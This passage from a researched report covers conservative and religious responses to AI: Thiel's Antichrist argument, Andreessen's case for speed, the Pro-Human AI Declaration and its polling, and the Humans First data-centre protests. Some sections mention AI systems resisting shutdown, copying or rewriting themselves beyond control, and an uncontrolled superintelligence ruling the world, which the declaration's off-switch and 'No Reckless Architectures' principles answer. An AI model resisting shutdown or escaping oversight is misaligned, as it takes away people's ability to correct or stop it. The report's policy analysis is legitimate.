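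Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could end the world. People frightened by these risks will want an authority that can stop anyone from building such things. The authority must be worldwide, because the dangerous work could move to any country outside it. It would have to watch laboratories and data centres everywhere, and its opponents could not flee abroad. A government with those powers might never lose them. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, by his friend and fellow investor Lonsdale, quotes Thiel telling Douthat that one-world governance is the "default political solution" to existential risks.

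Thiel identifies this government with the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, will rule just before the end of the world. In his first letter to the Thessalonians, Paul warns that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel expects the Antichrist to win power by promising both. On a tape quoted by Arc, he said that asking whether there should be one world or not is the same as asking "antichrist or Armageddon". Fortune (2026) reported that he described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science" and named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky as the kind of people he had in mind. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel thinks they are helping to build the institutions a future tyrant would need, though he doesn't accuse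 them of knowingly serving evil.

Thiel wants to avoid both Armageddon and the Antichrist. His solution draws on the *katechon*, Paul's term for a mysterious force that holds back the "man of lawlessness". In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow, a critic, fairly summarizes Thiel's view that entrepreneurs who are free to innovate can help restrain the Antichrist by keeping technology moving too fast for any single power to capture it.

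Most of this argument doesn't depend on the theology, and it's a serious objection to Miller. A treaty banning superintelligence would need inspectors with access to advanced chips in every major country, and governments tend to keep emergency powers. Supporters of a treaty can point out that international inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades without becoming a world government. They can also argue that Thiel's solution could lead to what he fears, because a company that controlled a superintelligence, or a superintelligence that nobody controlled, might rule the world more completely than any regulator.

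At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, Thiel accused Pope Leo of acting as a Chinese communist agent. He based the charge on a more conventional argument, that Leo's encyclical might influence American policymakers but China's leaders would ignore it, so it would slow only one side in the race. The audience laughed, according to National Catholic Reporter.

Two weeks later, in *First Things*, Thiel and Wolfe cited a different pope in support of their views. In a long extract published in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), they argue that Benedict XVI believed he was living at the end of time but mostly kept it to himself. They suggest that he saw signs of the Antichrist in the liberal theologian Hans Küng, who hoped that dialogue between religions would bring peace between nations. Many conservative Catholics revere Benedict, so this gives Thiel a papal authority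 to set against Leo's. Thiel also has a link to JD Vance, the most prominent Catholic in the administration. National Catholic Reporter noted that Thiel donated $15 million to support Vance's Senate campaign, and that Vance credits Thiel with a major part in his becoming Catholic.

### How theologians answered him

Farrow's main reply is that the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon doesn't come from the Bible. In scripture the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his end there, so nobody could choose one to avoid the other. Farrow also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus Christ. He writes, "Deploying Christian symbols to express a thought does not make the thought Christian." He also doubts that people who sell surveillance software are the right ones to hold back tyranny.

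Decades ago, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to ideas about the *katechon* from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazis. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), Palaver rejects the idea that Christians need a political power to protect them from the Antichrist. He draws on the French thinker René Girard, who was Thiel's mentor. In Palaver's reading, Girard considered sincere Christian faith and practice enough to restrain evil.

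In an interview on the Italian site Astrid, the Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro said that Thiel reduces the history of Christianity to two categories to fit a conclusion he had already reached. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised Pope Francis on AI, compared Thiel's Rome lectures to "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). Word on Fire, Bishop Barron's media ministry, pointed out that earlier Christians had proposed Nero, Martin Luther, Napoleon and Ronald Reagan as the Antichrist.

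These replies seriously damage Thiel's theology, but they do little to answer his political worry. The frequent complaint about his motives doesn't do much to answer it either. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That is grounds for suspicion, but a man with money at stake can still be right about world government. Lichtenberg's argument that the theory closes the debate is more persuasive. If people who regulate AI are the Antichrist's foot soldiers, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Miller's talk of apostates makes it similarly hard to discuss a particular company's safety plan.

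Not all conservative Christians have rejected Thiel. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* faulted the press for its ignorance of the Bible and suggested that Thiel's early endorsement of Trump had biased some of his Christian critics. The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026) criticized parts of his theology but refused to side with the protesters in Rome. *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic*, an essay in *First Things*, found real insight in his fear of a leader who exploits people's terror. These articles can't show how many churchgoers have heard Thiel's argument or believe it.

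### The duty to build

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a moral case for speed without using scripture. Hawley seems to have had Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in mind when he mocked the claim that AI "will save the world". The essay calls developing AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children ...". Andreessen expects AI to give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. If AI would also find cures sooner, then delaying it would mean that people die waiting for them. In a manifesto later that year, he called such deaths "a form of murder".

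The argument for speeding up AI to save lives is strong if AI is likely to save many people and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone, the same concern for human life counts in favour of caution. Andreessen avoids this problem by denying that AI is dangerous, since he thinks it is only software and has no wish to kill anybody. He called the people who worry about AI risk a millenarian cult, and Miller said the same of the people who build AI.

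Andreessen's manner may hurt him with believers more than his argument does. In a November 2025 post on X, quoted by TORCH, Pope Leo repeated that innovation can share in the divine act of creation and asked developers for moral discernment. Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. A later survey tested how the public responded to Andreessen's and Hawley's words.

Christians who want to build AI can use much of the same scripture as those who want restraint, including the command in Genesis to rule the earth. In Exodus, God fills the craftsman Bezalel with his Spirit to make the tabernacle's furnishings, which suggests that technical skill can be a gift from God. In an earlier essay for First Things, Thiel pointed out that the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, and took this as a reason not to long for a simpler past. But the passage he quoted describes the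 city "coming down out of heaven from God", so it is weak support for human engineering.

The English philosopher Francis Bacon wrote in 1605 that knowledge should serve the glory of God and "the relief of man's estate", meaning the easing of human hardship. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* links Silicon Valley's humanism to this ambition and contrasts it with the Church's emphasis on human limits. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, since a Catholic who builds software to detect tuberculosis in poor countries could cite both Bacon and Pope Leo.

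The biblical case for building AI is much stronger for a tool that people use than for a machine that would pursue its own goals and that nobody could switch off, because such a machine might take over the rule that Genesis gives to humans. The evangelicals who wrote to Trump in May 2025 drew roughly this line. An accelerationist who believes AI will always remain a tool sees no need for it, so the disagreement between them is more about technology than scripture.

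### Believers inside the AI companies

Charles Camosy, a Catholic bioethicist at Creighton University, disputes the view that the AI industry is at war with religion. He had himself linked AI with the rise of transhumanism in an interview with Catholic News Agency (2025). He has since attended two gatherings at Anthropic's headquarters. The first was a meeting of Christian academics and leaders that Christopher Olah did much to organise. In *Pope Leo's encyclical comes just in time* (2026), Camosy wrote that the people he met had "a genuine desire to dialogue and partner". By October he was arguing in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026) that transhumanism has a foothold in the industry, but that many people at AI companies share the Church's view of the human person.

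Camosy still found Anthropic's account of human dignity thin. The company has written a constitution that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. He thinks the constitution asserts that people have equal dignity without explaining why, whereas Catholics can base that claim, as Leo does, on people being made in the image of God.

Other evidence partly supports him. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?* reports that Brian Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University, also found Anthropic's staff sincere, although some Christians at the meeting had first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies. *National Catholic Register*'s *The Patrons of Catholic 'Tech Bros'* describes Taylor Black, a devout Catholic with a major role in Microsoft's AI work. But Dougherty (2026) wrote in *National Review*'s *Conservative Ethos Missing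 in Silicon Valley* that there is "no conservatism in the regnant worldviews" there. Both men could be right, since liberal engineers may believe firmly in human dignity and the few conservative ones may have little influence.

Camosy mainly knows one company, Anthropic, which invited him and which he supported in court. He helped lead a brief by 14 Catholic moral theologians in its lawsuit against the Department of War, arguing that humans must remain responsible for lethal decisions. His account is good evidence that the people he met are sincere, but it doesn't show how common their views are. Those views also wouldn't prevent an accident, especially under the commercial pressures that Olah described in Rome.

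Religious language does not by itself favour restraint. Miller and Thiel both warn conservatives against a false saviour, which is a machine for Miller and a government for Thiel. The Bible does not settle which of these is more likely to escape human control, so a Christian choosing between their arguments has to judge that on other grounds.

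## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and polls on keeping humans in charge

Miller and Thiel spoke to audiences that shared much of their politics or their faith. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) was written for conservatives, trade unionists, clergy and computer scientists all to sign, so it relies neither on scripture nor on hostility to the left. Its first demand is that humans stay in charge of AI. In a poll the institute ran, large majorities, including most Trump voters, preferred this vision to the alternative they were offered. But Republicans agree just as readily with plain warnings about losing control of AI, so it is hard to say what the new wording adds.

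### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute gathered about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026. Nguyen reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an article for The Verge, that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The group included church leaders, union officials, activists who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and people from Trump's MAGA movement. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, had invited him to New Orleans and an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan.

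The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures program, said this was "a very deliberate design choice", made because she had watched corporate interests take over other conferences. In 2017 the institute had invited people from the industry, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among those who endorsed its principles for AI research.

The Future of Life Institute's guest list for the meeting includes two staff members of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, and the executive editor of *American Affairs*, a journal popular with the nationalist right. It also includes a rabbi and the official who leads AI governance for the Latter-day Saint church. Neither Heritage nor the church is on the institute's list of organisations that signed, so their staff may have come only to listen.

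It is unclear how much of the text came from the guests. The institute wrote the preamble itself. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, opened the meeting by warning of a "race to replace" humans, according to *Keep the Future Human*, by Richardson, a participant from an interfaith group. The same phrase dominates the preamble. The principles went through several workshops before the coalition ratified the text in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped with the drafting. Nguyen reported that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. However, a version of the text from the Future of Life Institute says signers agree only with "the spirit of" the principles, so Bannon's signature doesn't commit him to all of them.

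Reaching religious people was part of the plan. The institute employs a moral theologian, Brian Boyd, as its liaison to American faith groups. Will Jones, who leads the institute's religious work, called religious communities "influential avenues for change" in his biography for the event. Richardson's account suggests that the interest was also sincere. In a session on dignity, participants traced personhood to human vulnerability and relationships of love as well as to reason. They considered congregations essential partners because people trust them, but noted that many congregations feel unprepared to discuss AI.

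### The principles and the people who signed them

The published declaration has 33 principles under five headings. The first is "Keeping Humans in Charge", and the others cover concentrated power, family life and childhood, personal freedom and privacy, and the legal responsibility of AI companies. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles. A draft from the New Orleans meeting lists one principle twice, under different headings, which probably explains the difference.

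More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration. Conservative signatories include Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Geoffrey Miller, and Ryan Anderson and Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center. Among evangelicals, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore signed, as did Kelly Monroe Kullberg of the American Association of Evangelicals. The organisations include the Institute for Family Studies, the Alliance for Secure AI and Humans First. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, also signed, although the institute had kept his industry out of the drafting.

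Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, one of the conservatives who endorsed the declaration, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Toscano was blaming Trump's administration, whereas the evangelicals who wrote to Trump in 2025 had praised him.

Many of these signers were already allies of the institute. Bannon, Beck, Kim and Moore had signed its October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and Miller had called for a ban the month before. Their support for the declaration therefore doesn't show that talk of keeping humans in charge has persuaded conservatives who were unmoved by talk of risk.

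### Technical demands in human terms

The institute had practical reasons to change its language. In 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for six months. Dawn reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's efforts as "AI doomerism". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation also signed the declaration.

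Several of the principles are long-standing proposals from AI safety research. One is the off-switch, which addresses the worry that a very capable system would resist shutdown. The signers ask that human operators be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. A voter can agree with that without having heard any theory about AI systems' goals.

The signers also oppose systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The technical reasons again concern control. Switching off one computer achieves little if a system has copied itself to a thousand, and last month's safety tests may no longer apply to a system that can rewrite itself. The principle, headed "No Reckless Architectures", could restrict much more than careless engineering. By Richardson's account, Aguirre told the meeting that Claude could already write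 and improve its own code. Depending on what counts as autonomous, the principle might forbid work that leading companies are already doing.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration repeats the call in the institute's 2025 statement to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The prohibition is third under "Keeping Humans in Charge", after two principles about human authority over machines and just before the off-switch principle. Readers who accept the first two principles may see the prohibition as following naturally from them.

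The declaration appeals to family and faith mainly in its preamble, which describes the race to replace people as a threat to "the human experiences of childhood and family, faith, and community". One principle is that AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith communities or local ties, and another protects religious practice. But the declaration treats religion as something people value, never as a source of authority. It doesn't mention God or the image of God. The word "dignity" appears once, in a phrase about AI tools that "enhance human dignity". Pope Leo would probably object to that phrase, since he teaches that human worth doesn't depend on anything a tool could improve.

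The longest passage on dignity came from the left, in a supplementary statement by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body separate from the AFL-CIO union federation. The institute called work "an essential element of human dignity" and asked for stronger bargaining rights. Many Republicans would reject that request, but the institute's view of work is close to Catholic social teaching.

The declaration's breadth is a drawback for campaigners who worry mainly about superintelligence, because only one of the 33 principles mentions it. A politician can praise the declaration and quote its lines on children and chatbots without mentioning that principle.

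### The institute's poll

On February 19 and 20, 2026, the institute and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely voters through online panels, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the exact questions. The question on human control asked people to choose between two short paragraphs. The first began "AI must stay under human control" and said that people should decide what to delegate, understand what the system is doing and be able to stop it, that powerful AI needs a dependable off-switch, and that its builders should be honest about its abilities. In the second, AI would "run with more independence because speed and scale matter", while engineers kept it safe through monitoring and quick fixes. Respondents preferred the first paragraph by 77% to 11%.

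Respondents also compared two longer paragraphs, one summing up the whole declaration and the other the case against it, and preferred the pro-human one by 80% to 10%. When they rated each principle separately, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus on its safety. Another 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure, a larger unsure share than for any other principle about human control.

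The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) breaks down results by 2024 vote only for the longer pair. Trump voters chose the pro-human version by 73% to 14%, and 89% of Harris voters chose it. The institute reports that the same pattern held on the other questions but doesn't give the numbers.

These results are hard to interpret because the wording combines many claims. The first paragraph on human control contains at least four, and the longer pro-human paragraph adds others about monopolies, children, privacy and corporate liability. Someone who cares only about their daughter's chatbot would choose the same answer as someone who fears superintelligence, so the total doesn't show how many people hold each concern.

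The opposing paragraphs are also weaker than the arguments conservatives hear. Trump resists slowing AI because of China, and David Sacks warns about giving governments power over AI. The paragraph in favour of AI independence included neither argument. Respondents who chose it had to accept less human oversight for the sake of speed, which few Republican politicians would defend in those terms. Someone who believes America must beat China but also wants an off-switch would probably choose the institute's side. The 77% therefore includes people who would oppose much of the declaration if it became a bill.

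Answers to the poll could vary for reasons unrelated to the principles. The questionnaire accidentally included one principle twice, with the same wording: that companies must be honest about what their systems can do. Under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", 83% agreed with it. Twenty-six questions later, under a heading about corporate accountability, 76% did. The drop is more likely due to tired or careless respondents than to the change of heading, because strong disagreement was also higher on nearly all the other late questions, whatever their subject.

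Voters also compared principles two at a time, which is a fairer test of what matters most to them. They chose the general principle that humanity must remain in control in 70% of its comparisons and the one against exploiting children emotionally in 69%. They chose the off-switch in 60% and the principle protecting free speech and religious practice in 58%. They chose the principle on family, friendship and faith communities in only 43%, the same as the prohibition on superintelligence. Religious conservatives might rank these differently, but the institute published no results by religion.

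### Plainer questions about risk

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules on AI, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Like the Future of Life Institute, it used online panels, weighted the results by 2024 vote and checked whether respondents were paying attention. Neither organisation is neutral, and the AI Policy Institute's founder, Daniel Colson, was on the guest list for New Orleans. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes three short statements about controlling AI, with answers by party. In the table, the first number is the share who agreed with the statement or chose it, and the second is the share who disagreed or chose the alternative.

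| Poll | What people read | All voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Human control, against more independence for AI | 77% / 11% | Not published |
| Future of Life Institute | The combined pro-human paragraph, against fast development | 80% / 10% | 73% / 14% (Trump voters) |
| Future of Life Institute | Human operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly | 83% / 3% | Not published |
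| AI Policy Institute | There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should see that someone addresses it | 84% / 7% | 82% / 6% (Republicans) |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% / 8% | 83% / 8% (Republicans) |
| AI Policy Institute | There should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 86% / 6% | 83% / 9% (Republicans) |

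Republicans strongly supported the AI Policy Institute's three statements, which don't mention dignity, family or faith. But the statements aren't purely technocratic risk language either, since they contain no probabilities, cite no experts, and include a demand for an off-switch, which is itself a human-control message. The first statement also combines two claims, so some of the 82% may only have wanted Congress to pay attention.

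The gap between 82% and 73% doesn't show that talk of risk works better on the right, because the questions had different formats. The 73% comes from a choice between two paragraphs, while the 82% comes from a single statement that people could accept or reject. People tend to agree with statements presented on their own, whatever the subject. The two institutes also questioned different people nearly four months apart. One reported results for Trump voters and the other for self-described Republicans, which are overlapping but different groups.

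The two questions about an off-switch allow the closest comparison. In the group of voters who saw the demand under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", 83% agreed, compared with 86% in the group who saw it without that heading. There is no sign that the heading helped, but the wording of the demand also differed, and the gap is within the margin of error.

Neither institute randomly assigned voters to different wordings or included a group that read no message, so it is unclear from the results whether the human-control wording persuaded many Republicans or they already wanted an off-switch. Agreement was also so high that even an excellent message could not have raised it much. Better wording might make people care more about the issue or base their vote on it, but neither poll measured that.

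### Support when people see the other side

Republican support was lower than for an off-switch when the same AI Policy Institute poll asked about other policies and included opposing arguments. Republicans supported government safety tests on advanced models by 65% to 18% after reading arguments on both sides. They supported working with other countries on shared safety standards by 49% to 33% after reading that China might continue without restrictions. Because these policies differ from an off-switch, the opposing arguments are not the only possible reason for the lower support.

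Republican support for banning more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building anything stronger than current systems, 56% preferred the ban. Only 18% chose the ban when the alternative was a set of safety requirements for companies, which 69% preferred. This ban is stricter than the declaration's because it would cover systems well short of superintelligence. Still, many Republicans who say companies shouldn't build uncontrollable machines would apparently accept rules that let development continue.

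### Young conservatives who would give AI power

Some young conservatives are willing to give machines far more authority than the declaration would allow. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between October 31 and November 2, 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) reports that 41% would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49% would oppose it. Conservatives were the group most in favour of this and two even more drastic proposals, according to figures in The Washington Times (2025).

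| What an advanced AI system would control | All aged 18–39 | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most public policy decisions | 41% | 55% | 45% | 28% |
| Which rights individuals and families have | 36% | 50% | 34% | 25% |
| The world's largest militaries | 35% | 49% | 33% | 24% |

Religious voters were more willing than nonreligious voters to give AI control of policy. In detailed results from Rasmussen Reports, half of evangelicals and 51% of Catholics supported the idea, compared with 19% of atheists. Support was 54% among people who called religion very important in their daily lives and 22% among those who said it was not at all important. Support differed much less by party than by ideology, with 46% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats in favour.

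There are good reasons to doubt that half of young conservatives want to be governed by AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that pollsters began the question by telling respondents that many Americans are unhappy with government officials, agencies and politicians, and also asked them to imagine that AI had continued to improve. Some people who take surveys of young adults click through carelessly, which can greatly inflate support for an unusual proposal. Among adults of all ages, Rutgers found very little support for letting AI make even individual decisions, such as whether to grant parole, without supervision.

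In the poll, 55% of conservatives were in favour, and they made up a little under half of all supporters. The Christian Post's *Survey*, which reported the poll to a largely evangelical readership, added to the confusion by stating that the people in favour "included 55% who self-identified as conservatives". A reader could take this to mean that most supporters were conservative.

Even if careless answers account for much of the support, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives or believers especially distrust machines. An earlier survey of 1,067 likely voters of all ages, conducted by Rasmussen Reports for Heartland in spring 2025, also gives little support to that idea. It found that 73% of conservatives and 74% of liberals were concerned about AI. Conservatives were almost evenly divided on whether people would use AI more to empower individuals (39%) or to control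 them (42%). Liberals were more pessimistic, at 31% to 46%, while evangelicals, at 34% to 45%, were close to the average voter.

Donald Kendal, who directed the Heartland research, told The Washington Times that conservatives are more cynical about institutions and more willing to accept radical reforms. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at a Christian university in Ohio, likewise thought the answers reflected dissatisfaction with government more than optimism about technology. If they are right, the phrase "humans in charge" may be less persuasive to young conservatives than expected, because the humans now in charge include the politicians and officials they distrust.

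## Humans First and the dispute over who speaks for conservatives

A promise to keep humans in charge may not reassure conservatives who distrust politicians. Humans First promises them, more specifically, that ordinary Americans, instead of technology billionaires, will make decisions about AI. But employees of an AI safety organisation founded the group, and some conservatives now call it fake.

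### From a church hall to "America First"

By May 2025 Joe Allen, then at *War Room*, was using the phrase "Humans First" to sum up his beliefs about AI. He objects mainly to transhumanism, which he thinks should trouble Christians because it claims that human invention can supersede God's creation. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical and policy research. Allen told *Transformer* that they began discussing a new group that summer. He doubted that AI would ruin humanity, but he thought the researchers' warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to build a movement on.

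Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026, the month Allen attended the New Orleans meeting. It launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan organisation with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left-wing coalition. CAIS staff had asked people in AI safety who could lead the right-wing one, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended Amy Kremer. Both had been organisers in the Tea Party, the right-wing movement against taxes and federal power that began in 2009. Kremer had run its national bus tours, and Steinhauser valued her ability to gather large crowds.

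One evening that March, more than fifty New Yorkers met at St. Michael's Church in Manhattan. According to Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, all three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising, and some of the audience wore merchandise for the city's socialist mayor. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that one of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, had risen to prominence in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The group had chosen the church because AI companies were spending heavily on the local congressional race. Its organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, but at this stage they were also still suggesting that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

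The partnership between left and right ended a month later. In April, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as its chair. She told the Examiner that the two sides had different vocabularies and worked in completely different ways, and she thought conservatives would not trust a group with official ties to the left. Transformer concluded that criticism from accelerationists, some of whom Trump listened to, also seemed to have contributed significantly to the split. Allen left because he wanted to stay outside both parties. McCoy helped to separate the left coalition, then departed too. Several of Kremer's new staff and advisers had worked on Trump's campaigns.

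### The protests of July 18

In June Kremer announced a national day of protest against data centres, with rallies planned in at least 13 places across five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The list grew quickly because local groups could sign up themselves. On the morning of July 18, protests were expected in at least 125 places, according to Volcovici and Baertlein's *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (2026). Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) put the final count at 142 protests in 42 states. Texas had 18, more than any other state, and Georgia had 11.

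Nobody has published a total attendance figure. Reuters reported about a dozen people in Atlanta, another dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in the California desert. Transformer's reporter saw more than 30 in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. If those four events were typical, fewer than 4,000 people took part nationwide. Kremer compares her campaign to the early Tea Party, whose protests on a single day in April 2009 drew about 300,000 people, by a common estimate. Local organisers told Reuters that turnout in Atlanta and some rural areas was lower than they had expected, though the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, said he was "thrilled".

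The protesters were politically mixed. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* reports that a *New York Post* writer thought the Kenilworth crowd was "mostly lefties", but Transformer met Democrats, Republicans and people who had given up on both parties. Few of those protesters knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the event, learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand to ask whether the group supported white nationalism. The protests are therefore weak evidence that conservative language brings out conservatives, since many protesters had not heard it or were not conservatives.

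It is also unclear how many people came because of AI itself. The group's website listed secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise as dangers of data centres. Kremer also mentioned "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". She and some local organisers told Reuters that they did not support moratoriums on approving data centres, although protesters in Kenilworth wanted development to stop immediately.

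The campaign continued with a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour through states with important midterm races. Talcott (2026) pointed out in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* that Kremer is a member of the Republican National Committee, so the tour put a party official at odds with the president. Raju (2026) reported in *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln* that the bus was due to leave Dallas on September 10 and had reached Lincoln, Illinois, by late September.

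### How the group talks about billionaires

Humans First has the tagline "technology should serve humans ... not replace them", which Pope Leo and most AI companies could agree with. In the April press release, Kremer also named an enemy, saying that the "same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" and silenced doubters about COVID now wanted a free hand to develop dangerous AI. Her listeners can accept this argument without a theory of how a machine might escape control, as long as they believe that the people building it have already wronged them.

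This specifies which humans should be in charge, which the phrase "humans in charge" leaves open. It also directs most of the suspicion at the owners. A supporter who dislikes Mark Zuckerberg because Facebook suspended Trump might be content with a superintelligence built by a patriotic company, even if nobody could switch it off.

Kremer's demands are more technical than her language. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a letter that Humans First had organised. They warned that AI systems could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. They compared AI with aviation and nuclear systems, and asked Trump to require testing and government approval before release. Researchers have long made similar requests, but the signers put theirs in the language of "America First" and condemned "unelected elites" who experiment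 on the public.

About three dozen church leaders also signed, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, but the signers' main concerns were security, children, workers and the American "way of life". Their attack on unelected elites is in tension with their demand for government testing and approval, because unelected officials would presumably do much of that work.

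### "Algorithmic immigrants" in Dallas

Allen kept campaigning after he left Humans First. On September 9, he debated the investor and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale in front of a right-wing audience in Dallas, while Republicans held a midterm convention across town. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, quotes him calling the data centre "this incubator for algorithmic immigrants". According to Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’*, Allen used the term five times. He said AI companies were training replacements for American workers and called this "the greater replacement". The phrase plays on the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants.

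Geoffrey Miller had compared AI systems to immigrants a year earlier, mostly in connection with jobs, but Allen took the comparison further. When Lonsdale asked what he had against data centres, Allen asked why anyone would object to a mosque in their neighbourhood, and answered that "the people in there aren't like me" and want a different future. He then said that AI systems had "already broken out and invaded other companies", and gave Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as his example.

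The argument about control is that when someone builds a machine, other people need the power to inspect it and stop it. The argument about invasion treats AI systems as outsiders with loyalties of their own, so the natural response is to keep them out. This second argument is easier to grasp for a listener who already wants a closed border, and it fits one real danger, a system that gets into computers without permission. But it can hide the company's responsibility, because immigrants decide to move, whereas a company trains an AI system, chooses where to run it and pays for the electricity.

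Allen held the companies responsible. He asked the audience to imagine a corporation's employees whispering to a child to kill himself, and said the law would punish them. This is a better argument than the one about immigrants because it treats the machine's conduct as the company's and would lead to a rule a court could apply.

Allen explained what was wrong with machines by likening them to Muslims and migrants. This comparison also conflicts with the dignity framing, because it works only if listeners already see some human beings as a menace. A Catholic who agrees with Leo about migrants would have good reason to reject it.

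The audience seems to have liked Allen. Smith, who edits Semafor, thought Allen dominated the debate. Gizmodo's reporter, who was not in the room, judged from the applause that the crowd was fairly evenly split at first and favoured Allen by the end. Neither account mentions a vote. The applause could also have been for other things Allen said, since he complained about AI tutors and surveillance, and said billionaires had made decisions for "people like me" without consulting them. He may also have benefited from a weak opponent. Lonsdale blamed "psyops from China" for some of the opposition to AI, and Allen replied that the claim relied partly on a report about 200 little-seen accounts. Evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign against data centres is thin, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

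Allen also said the only solution would be intervention by "big daddy gummint". A right-wing crowd applauded him even though he wanted more government, which suggests that conservatives' hostility to AI companies can rival their hostility to the state.

### The charge that the group is a front

Kremer's critics say she is the conservative face of somebody else's campaign. They usually mean effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fund AI safety or work on it, and about 70% described themselves as left-leaning in a 2024 survey. Jordan Schachtel made the fullest version of the charge in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in his newsletter, The Dossier. He called Humans First "a censorship vehicle" disguised as something that lovers of liberty could believe in.

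Other conservative outlets reported on the group's links with the left. Berrien reported in the Daily Wire article *Fake MAGA?* that the group organised its protests through Action Network, a platform that promotes itself as a tool for progressive causes. Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, drew on a Fox News review that found Green Party members among the organisers of protests in Illinois. The table separates claims supported by records or participants from critics' conclusions.

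| Subject | What records or participants support | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
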